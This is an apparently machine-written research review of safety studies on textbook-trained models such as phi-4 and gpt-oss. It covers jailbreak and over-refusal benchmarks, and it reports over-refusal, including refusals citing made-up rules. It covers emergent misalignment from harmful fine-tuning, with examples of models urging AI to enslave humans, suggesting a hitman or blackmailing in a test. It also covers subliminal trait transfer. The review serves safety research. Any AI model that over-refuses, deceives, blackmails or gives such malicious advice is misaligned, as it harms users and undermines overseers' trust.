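Published tests become less useful when developers train on them or on similar material. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) therefore generated new harmful prompts from reports of real incidents, and used Wikipedia to generate new harmless prompts that sound dangerous. phi-4 ranked second of 24 models on an older safety leaderboard, with a score of 99.0%, but 13th on the new prompts. It may have memorised older test questions, but the drop could also have occurred because the older score included tests that look for toxic language in a model's answers instead of checking whether it refuses.

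The last column below gives an average score on older over-refusal tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look harmful. A higher score there means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers to new harmful prompts | New harmless prompts refused | Score on older over-refusal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14B) | 13.3% | 10.8% | 86.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.6% | 0.4% | 93.1 |
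| Gemma-3-27B | 14.5% | 0.3% | 94.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 21.8% | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9% | 16.1% | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 12.7% | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.3% | 1.3% | 94.0 |

Gemma-3-12B, the closest model to phi-4 in size, gave about as many unsafe answers as phi-4 but refused hardly any harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B gave fewer unsafe answers than gpt-oss-20b and refused fewer harmless requests. Llama-3.3-70B refused almost no harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful ones. On these numbers, phi-4 is neither unusually safe nor especially good at refusing.

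However, the study's figures for phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B conflict. When checking whether the choice of judge mattered, Deniz and colleagues list unsafe rates of 27.7% for phi-4 and 86.5% for Gemma-3-27B, from the same judge as in their main results. A second judge, LlamaGuard 4, gave rates of 3.7% and 24.6%. The study therefore doesn't establish whether phi-4 is about level with Gemma-3-27B or much safer. The results for gpt-oss are more stable. The main judge is a version of gpt-oss trained to classify content, so it might have favoured the gpt-oss models, but LlamaGuard 4 rated both of them even safer.

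In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at the networking company Cisco attacked eight open-weight models, including phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b, and found that attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that success rates ranged from 25.86%, against Google's Gemma-3-1B, to over 92%. Gemma-3-1B was therefore more resistant than phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b, but it is so small that it may have had trouble following the attacks.

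### OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by inserting known jailbreaks into four kinds of harmful requests: non-violent crime, violence, abuse and disinformation, and sexual content. Across the four kinds, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 96.0% to 98.2%, and OpenAI's closed-weight o4-mini 97.4% to 99.1%.

The models were much better at resisting well-known jailbreak tricks than at handling a harder set of conversations meant to resemble real use, most of them with several turns. In the conversations about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69.2% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 65.6%, compared with 65.8% for o4-mini.

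The gpt-oss models were also worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the system message (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) forbade the model to say a phrase except under a secret condition, and a user tried to make the model say it. gpt-oss-120b withheld the phrase 78.0% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 63.9% and o4-mini 91.7%. A business that relies on such instructions to restrict its assistant therefore gets less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini.

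OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss and o4-mini provides little evidence about the effect of the training corpus. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for its other reasoning models, so the two models' similar results could easily come from similar post-training.

### Which ability is weakest?

The Phi-3 results don't support the idea that textbook-trained models learn too little about malice to recognise it well. In Microsoft's tests of how well models detect hateful statements in ToxiGen, Phi-3 models scored 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 for Mistral 7B and 0.57 for Gemma 7B. Phi-2 scored only 0.59, so later changes in size, data or post-training overcame whatever weakness it had. Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium were trained on much more web text than the earliest Phi models, and a model trained more heavily on textbook-style data might do worse.

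Recognition of toxic text was weaker outside English. In all seven languages Microsoft tested, Phi-3.5-mini agreed with human toxicity ratings less than Mistral-Nemo did. But Mistral-Nemo has three times as many parameters as Phi-3.5-mini, and Phi-3.5-MoE did about as well as Mistral-Nemo in several languages.

In a harder test, Deniz and colleagues disguised the harm by asking models to perform innocent-sounding tasks on documents that contained private details. phi-4 leaked details in only 0.1% of redaction tasks, but in 99.6% of requests to paraphrase a record. The average leak rate for paraphrasing was 93.9% across all the models, so the predicted failure to see harm behind polite wording is not peculiar to textbook-trained models.

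Textbook-trained models have a more consistent problem telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless XSTest requests as Llama-3, and phi-4 refused far more of the new harmless prompts than Gemma-3-12B. But Phi-2 refused almost none, which suggests that safety post-training caused the over-refusal. Other developers' models also over-refuse. Claude 3.5 refused 32.2% of the new harmless prompts, more than either phi-4 or gpt-oss. A textbook corpus could still make the difference harder to learn in post-training, because it contains few examples of people discussing dangerous things for ordinary reasons.

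There is little evidence about how useful the refusals are, because these tests count refusals without grading what else the assistant offers. Microsoft's red team noticed that Phi-3.5-MoE often refused in English when the request was in another language, which is a poor way to refuse even when refusing is right. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss includes no over-refusal test. Early users complained that the models refused too readily and sometimes cited rules they had apparently made up, but these complaints don't show how often this happened.

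### How much can the corpus explain?

Wang, He and colleagues suggest that textbook-quality data may have helped Phi-3-mini outperform Llama-3.2-3B, which was trained on nearly three times as many tokens. They call the link preliminary and non-causal because the models also differ in architecture and post-training. Their other results give several reasons to think the corpus explains little of the difference.

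Post-training can have a large effect on how easily a model is jailbroken. MiniCPM-2B, a small Chinese model, has one version that went through fine-tuning and another that also went through preference training. The average attack success rate was 41.7% for the first and 60.5% for the second. That 19-point gap is three times the gap between Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and a developer might not expect preference training to make a model more vulnerable. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and had too few examples of refusal, which weakened what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

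Changes unrelated to textbook data can also affect how easily a model is jailbroken. The version of Phi-3-mini that accepts much longer prompts was 12 to 16 points easier to jailbreak with three attacks that use long prompts or conversations. General ability could also explain the results. Across the study's models, those that scored higher on the MMLU exam were less likely to answer plainly harmful questions, but more vulnerable to escalation and to the long prompt with a suffix. Phi-3-mini fits this pattern well. Textbook data was designed to improve exam performance, and that improvement may have made the model more resistant to simple requests without changing its values.

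Attack success rates also vary widely between models from the same developer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for four successive generations of Google's Gemma. Textbook data could therefore seem to make models harder to jailbreak when phi-4 is compared with the third generation, and easier when it is compared with the fourth.

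Training on textbooks may still make a model modestly harder to jailbreak. SafeLM and Synthetic Persona Pretraining showed that text written to teach safe behaviour can have this effect, but ordinary textbooks contain little such text. Results from the released models give no good reason to think that textbooks lower attack success by more than a few percentage points, and they are equally consistent with no effect.

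Microsoft's controlled runs for phi-4 came close to a suitable test but compared only the models' abilities. Researchers could separate the effect of the textbooks from that of the break-fix cycle by giving two of those models the same safety post-training, then measuring both attack success and over-refusal. They would need several training runs for each data mix, since a six-point difference could otherwise be chance.

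## Can harmful fine-tuning still corrupt such models?

Anyone who downloads phi-4 or gpt-oss can fine-tune it, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can prevent this. Resistance to jailbreak prompts offers little protection, because the attacker changes the model's weights. A few thousand bad examples can remove a model's refusals, and some kinds of examples also cause it to give malicious answers on subjects not covered in the training examples.

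### Insecure code and its side effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports the best-known case, a surprise finding from early 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. Its answers also included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice that a user fed up with a husband consider a hitman. On eight questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

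Those eight questions probably exaggerate the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the team chose them because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment differs from jailbreaking. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but were not broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually refused harmful requests but gave harmful advice that nobody had asked for. For example, an emergently misaligned model might refuse to help a tenant take revenge on a landlord, yet suggest something worse to a tenant who only asked how to recover a deposit.

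Insecure code alone does not cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for a security class, for example, fine-tuning on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character.

Safety training isn't the cause either. The team fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so the team presented the questions as part of a small web application, where the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. The comparison is rough, because some answers, such as a web page with a pop-up inviting visitors to join a cult, could count as either insecure code or malice. But the OpenAI team that found the toxic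 persona feature, whose work Betley and colleagues cite, also saw stronger misalignment in "helpful-only" models than in safety-trained ones. If a model can become misaligned without any safety training, it must already be vulnerable after pretraining, so a cleaner corpus looks like a promising defence.

### Four corpora, one result

That defence failed its most direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models, which differed only in the text about AI they had been trained on, on each of three harmful datasets that GPT-4o had written for an earlier study. The datasets pair innocent questions with subtly harmful answers about medicine, personal finance or extreme sports. The team then asked the models the eight questions from the original experiment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the team counted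 answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

All four models became misaligned on all three datasets. The rates varied, but no corpus consistently did better than the others. The model with positive documents about AI had been by far the best behaved before fine-tuning, but after training on risky financial advice, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model trained without discussion of AI argued that men should make most decisions. Misaligned choices also rose substantially on the team's own two-choice questions.

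This is strong evidence that adding a little text about well-behaved AI doesn't protect a model. It is weaker evidence about textbooks, because all four corpora were ordinary web text apart from the material on AI. The team also pretrained each model only once, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Being well aligned before fine-tuning may not protect a model much. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned before training on insecure code lost more alignment during it (a correlation of −0.60, even after controlling for model size). This may be partly because a model that starts with a higher score can drop further.

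If the Bayesian account of fine-tuning is right, any benefit from a cleaner pretraining corpus should appear only when the fine-tuning dataset is very small.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a harmful dataset can be and still misalign a model. After OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, or about 295, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set, while 1%, or 59 examples, had little effect. The researchers also ranked the examples by how strongly each one's training update pushed the model towards misaligned answers. The top 59, repeated until the model had trained for as long as on the full set, produced most of the misalignment, while the bottom 59 produced almost none.

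The Bayesian account can't explain why 59 examples failed in one pass but worked when repeated, since repetition adds no new evidence about the assistant. How far training moves the weights also matters. Still, going by these results, a better corpus might make a visible difference when the fine-tuning set has a few dozen to a few hundred examples. *Alignment Pretraining* tested only whole datasets. Repeating its experiment with 50, 100 and 200 examples would take little compute and be a much more sensitive test.

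Stopping training early is an easier defence for a developer who fine-tunes a model in good faith. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping before it appeared would have preserved at least 90% of the coding skill the model was being trained on. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work, because in their runs the model was still improving at the task after misalignment had begun. The two findings are compatible if stopping early sacrifices the last few per cent of the skill. Early stopping does not protect against someone who wants a malicious model.

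### A toy world in which pretraining matters

In one experiment, pretraining text changed how widely misalignment spread, but the text was artificial. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on a miniature language they had invented.

Each prompt in this language is a chain of "steps", which are short strings of tokens that stand for ideas. A domain determines which steps can follow which, much as medicine and finance have their own topics. A task determines which steps the answer should contain. Every task has two coherent answers. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step of the chain and the "misaligned" answer is the first. Neither answer is better, and the labels only let the team track how one habit spreads.

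The team varied the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, then trained each model to give aligned answers everywhere. Next, it fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers to one task in one domain and measured how much more often the model gave misaligned answers in other domains.

| Task | Spread with 32.5% misaligned pretraining text | Spread with 100% |
|---|---|---|
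| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |
| Easiest | 15% to 18% at every share | 15% to 18% at every share |

On the hardest task, the spread to other domains doubled. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the targeted domain, so the increase wasn't only due to fine-tuning working better in that domain. Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure matters mostly for tasks that a model hasn't learned well.

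This experiment gives some support for cleaner corpora, but the result is hard to extend to textbooks. Even the cleanest version had misaligned answers in about a third of its pretraining examples, whereas a developer would want to know the effect of reducing them from, say, 2% to 0.1%. The misaligned answers also lack the ill will that distinguishes real harmful text, since they only choose the first step instead of the last.

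But the team also found that, in a second toy world with six tasks, misalignment spread further across domains on tasks the model had learned well. Textbook data is meant to make a small model good at its tasks. If the toy result holds for real models, that skill could make the damage from harmful fine-tuning spread further.

### Tests on phi-4 and gpt-oss

There is little evidence on textbook-trained models themselves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice and on bad medical advice. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on the bad advice, the more harmful its answers to unrelated questions were. phi-4's loss on the financial advice fell quickly and soon levelled off.

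Zhang and colleagues don't describe phi-4 as an exception to the general pattern. But they trained only a few versions of it, and they analyzed training loss rather than whether phi-4 became more or less misaligned than Qwen. Even a clear difference in misalignment would be hard to attribute to training on textbooks, because phi-4 has less than half as many parameters as the Qwen models and was post-trained differently.

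Harmful fine-tuning does not seem to have made the gpt-oss models emergently misaligned in one test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tunes 12 open models from four families, including gpt-oss, on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds each. It counts a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version behaves significantly worse than the secure one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both seeds, and three other Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models met it with one. None of the gpt-oss models met it with either seed.

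Crediting the corpus for this would be a mistake, because seven models from several families showed no effect. Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, whereas the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion. Insecure code is also a weak way to misalign open models. When Paulo and colleagues used bad advice instead, every OLMo, Qwen and Llama model they tested became misaligned, including some with only 1 billion parameters, so a fair test of gpt-oss would use bad advice too.

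Neither study includes the smaller Phi models, but some of the models that became misaligned are similar to phi-4. Qwen3 also learned from a lot of model-written text, and Qwen3-235B was one of the two models that insecure code corrupted with both seeds. OLMo 3 was trained on a curated corpus, and Paulo and colleagues corrupted it with 295 pieces of career advice. Large amounts of synthetic or curated text clearly don't make a model immune. They might still reduce the damage, but only a controlled run could show that.

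### How widely models vary

A score for phi-4 would mean little unless we know how much ordinary models differ from one another. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the best comparison so far with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using the same settings, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 prompts. For each dataset, they left out prompts on the same subject, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it, for example, isn't showing emergent misalignment.

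Their score for a behaviour is the rise in its rate, r, as a share of the largest rise possible:

Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A score of zero means no change. The table gives the average score over all behaviours and datasets, the score for deception alone, and the change in the share of coherent answers.

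| Model | Average score | Deception | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

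Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped because the training method barely affected it. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Unusually, only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers contain full attention. In the other 48, the LoRA weights did not modify the part that passes information between tokens. An attacker who trained all the weights might be much more successful.

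The benchmark includes no Phi or gpt-oss model, but a low score for one wouldn't be remarkable, because the scores of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-31B differ almost threefold even though both come from the same company and neither is known for training on textbook-style data. Model size doesn't explain the ranking. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of the gaps could shrink with repeated runs.

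EMERGE also gives a reason for caution about reports of no effect. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, but the same fine-tuned models scored 0.18 for discrimination. A textbook-trained model that passed the usual questions could therefore have changed in ways those questions don't measure.

### How far does the damage spread?

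Zhang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning does not simply return a model to its base behavior, which is the case where a clean corpus would be most useful. In one test, they scored the harmlessness of answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a base model, after ordinary post-training, and after further training on insecure code. When a user complained about a husband, the three versions scored 68, 99 and 94. When the user wanted to make a quick buck and the answer had to be code, they scored 96, 100 and 74, so the corrupted model was much less safe than the base model on this question, despite being much safer on the first.

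Across many questions, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 on average, so misalignment isn't a return to the pretrained state. But the team could predict between a fifth and a half of the variation in the corrupted models' scores from internal activity recorded before the harmful training. The base model's activity predicted the scores about as well as the post-trained model's did. Pretraining therefore seems to influence which questions the corrupted models answer badly, even if it doesn't prevent the damage.

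Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give a simple account of which questions those are. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the fine-tuning prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

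After harmful fine-tuning, models gave the most evil answers to prompts close to the training data. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, because the team averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to do harm.

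The form of the fine-tuning data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They take these results as evidence against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. A model prompted to be evil was evil no matter how much the questions differed from the fine-tuning data, whereas a fine-tuned model was evil mainly on questions similar to that data.

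That finding rules out a complete change of character. It is less damaging to the version of the persona theory that Marks and colleagues defend, in which fine-tuning shifts a distribution over characters, because the shift could be larger in some contexts than in others. Either way, it weakens the hope that a corpus with few villains would contain the damage, because if harm spreads by similarity, it can spread even in a model that has read about few villains. A textbook-trained model might even be more vulnerable, since it has learned to treat most subjects in the same explanatory style, and ordinary questions could therefore lie closer to a set of bad advice. This is easy to check without training a new model, by measuring those distances in phi-4 and in a web-trained model of similar size.

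Fine-tuning data doesn't have to be harmful to corrupt a model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers from a chemistry forum. Models trained on the most upvoted answers became broadly misaligned, though less so than those trained on the most downvoted ones. Harmless chemistry text had also made the models whose pretraining included moral reflections more willing to comply with harmful requests.

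### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente call the damage to GPT-4o's ability to play different characters persona-model collapse, and they also found it in GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and with controls trained on secure code. Each model rated all 30 items of the moral questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times in each of the 100 roles.

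More than half of the rise in GPT-4o's extreme ratings also appeared in the benign control, which was fine-tuned on secure code, so that part came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. On a second questionnaire, about personality, the share of extreme ratings was 30% before fine-tuning, 27% after secure code and 60% after insecure code. This is better evidence that the harmful content matters, because only the insecure code raised the share.

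The characters also became less consistent. The measure of consistency, called robustness, is:

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers by the same character)

If a nurse's ratings of the same item vary by 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.4 afterwards, R falls from 10 to 2.5, a loss of 75%. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused the same average loss across the four models. The benign controls lost 60%, so most of the instability is again a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Unstable ratings usually varied by one point after fine-tuning on secure code, but GPT-4o's ratings sometimes reversed after insecure code. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and item, its highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart, compared with 2 in the control and none before fine-tuning.

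General damage to the models doesn't seem to be the cause. None of the four lost a detectable amount of accuracy on the MMLU exam, and GPT-4o answered perfectly when asked to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format. Qwen3-235B's internal activity in response to 1,000 role descriptions varied along fewer directions after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, as expected if the model represented differences between people more crudely. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice with gentler training settings had much smaller effects in the same direction.

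Xiao and colleagues use "persona collapse" differently, to mean too little variety among simulated people, as when a model plays a thousand survey respondents who all answer alike. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, by contrast, the characters' average answers moved about 70% further apart. A pirate and a nurse would disagree more than before, but in an all-or-nothing way, and the nurse might give a different answer when asked again.

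None of the models in these experiments was trained on textbook-style text in the way phi-4 was, although Qwen3 comes closer than the GPT models are known to. Textbooks contain few distinct voices, so phi-4 may play characters crudely even before harmful fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of that fine-tuning, researchers would need to compare its answers afterward with its original answers and with those of a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

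## What is inherited from the model that wrote the text?

The developer did not choose the advice in the invented textbook passage, which tells a tenant to write to the landlord and ask for receipts. It came from the generator model, and another model might have recommended a tenants' union. When such patterns recur over billions of tokens, a model trained on the text learns them along with the facts. Many are visible in the text, such as a warning attached to every mention of poison. Mistakes are visible too, such as the trees that Llama added when it rewrote the page about the Duluth lynchings. A developer can at least search for these patterns and mistakes. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against because the text passes on a trait without any visible sign of it.

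### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025, and others have since repeated the experiment many times. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and keep only answers that contain nothing but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of these answers. The student often picks cats when asked for its favourite animal.

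*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that in Cloud's experiments, student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it: training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version shows why the subject of the text doesn't matter. Let a be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Ja, where J records how much each output changes when each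 weight changes. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

b = η Jᵀ J a

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

a · b = η |Ja|²

A square can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whether the text is about cats or consists of numbers. But the student may not move far enough for the trait to show.

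The calculation fails if the student starts from different weights. The student's step then depends on all the differences between the two models' outputs, most of which have nothing to do with cats, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

### What this means for a newly pretrained model

phi-4 was pretrained from scratch, not from GPT-4o's weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect GPT-4o's hidden traits in it. A shared brand name makes no difference either. If Alibaba started Qwen3 from new random weights, text by earlier Qwen models falls outside the theorem too. The condition does hold when a developer fine-tunes a base model on answers from a finished version of that same model.

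Transfer can still happen without the guarantee. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models and counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
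| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, but most of it disappears without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After fine-tuning on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent.

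*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that traits are inherited because they correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. A direction taken from one version of OLMo-3-7B helped predict number sequences from another version, but directions from a different model family did not.

Models also inherit little early in pretraining. In tests where students learned from a teacher's next-token probabilities, Tang and colleagues found that students taken from step 2,000 of pretraining acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, but by step 4,000 they could acquire it. Pretraining lasted 143,000 steps, so this would protect a model only at the very beginning.

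Prose, such as the text of a textbook, seems to carry traits between model families more easily than lists of numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Rewritten text may carry the rewriting model's traits even if its meaning is unchanged. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences that were hostile to them, and a student model trained on the paraphrases still came to favour dolphins. Checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning would not have caught this. But both models were GPT-4.1 nano, so the experiment doesn't show that a new model would pick up traits from rewritten web pages in the same way.

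Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, as pretraining does, instead of a small set of added ones. It also depended on the system message. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the message used in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so full training doesn't always prevent it. Even so, for a new model trained on text from another model family, hidden signals seem a much smaller concern than the text's overt content.

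### Separating the teacher from the text

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student is trained on text the teacher wrote, so a trait that came from the teacher can't be distinguished from one that came from the subject matter. Askin and colleagues separated the two with distillation, in which the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token in a text that another model may have written. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers to one task in one domain, such as medical tutoring. The students started as copies of the original, well-behaved model.

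In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, the team swapped the texts between two teachers while keeping the prompts the same:

| Where the teacher was misaligned | Where the model that wrote the text was misaligned | Student's misaligned answers, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
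| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

The students' misalignment depended heavily on the teacher and little on which model wrote the text. The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. Students of the medical tutoring teacher gave misaligned answers to over 60% of medical tutoring questions, whichever model wrote the text. Students of the other teacher gave misaligned answers to under 10% of those questions.

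How much misalignment the student models inherited from their teachers depended on the training data. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers from teachers that were misaligned 83% of the time on average. Another model first filtered out harmful answers to the general prompts. Students trained on the remaining general answers gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. For students trained on the teachers' answers to maths problems, the rate was only 26%, despite over six times as many examples. Distillation on the reference solutions to the maths problems raised the rate to 22%, although no misaligned model had written those solutions.

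A textbook corpus gives a new model the generator's words but not its probabilities, and in these tests students trained on words alone usually inherited less. The students also started from the same weights as their teachers, so the percentages would probably be much lower for a model pretrained from scratch. If the pattern carries over, a flawed generator's maths exercises should do less harm than its general advice, which would favour a corpus like phi-4's.

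### Replacing a teacher's answers

Some traits resist filtering even when the teacher and student have different starting weights. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rather than to reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examined how the example answers pass on these traits. Both updates concern post-training, so neither is direct evidence about textbooks in pretraining.

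The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's post-training data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026 and committed blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when the team used OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models.

The team then changed only part of the data. For 734 of the prompts, an answer from one of the sources mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play.

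This difference fits the persona account, because deleting some of Gemini's answers leaves thousands of others that point to the same character, whereas replacing them adds evidence for a different one. Google DeepMind also considers that milder forms of the behaviour may remain in the other answers and that the student generalises from them. It treats the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. The student was less confused about dates than its teacher but blackmailed more often, so it did not simply copy the teacher. A third trait, distress at being told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher.

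A developer who finds a bad habit in a synthetic corpus might therefore do better to have a different generator rewrite the affected passages than to delete them. This would need testing in pretraining, where the student model has no established character to revert to.

### Borrowed names

The most noticeable sign of inheritance is a model that gives the wrong name for itself. *Who do LLMs self-identify as?* asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though wrong names made up only 8% of all answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude.

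When a model identifies itself as another model, that doesn't prove its developer trained it on the other model's output, since any recent web crawl contains chatbot transcripts. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that base models misidentify themselves far more often than post-trained ones. Under adversarial questioning, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B claimed another model's identity in about 21% of attempts, and the post-trained version did so in 0.1%. The confusion evidently existed before post-training, which mostly hid it.

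Lee and colleagues also compared several models' answers with those of GPT-4o. phi-4 scored 4.05 out of 5 for overall similarity, below DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. But it shared more two-word phrases with GPT-4o than any other model did, including an earlier version of GPT-4o. phi-4 seems to have picked up GPT-4o's wording, although the cause could be its post-training, which also used GPT-4o's answers.

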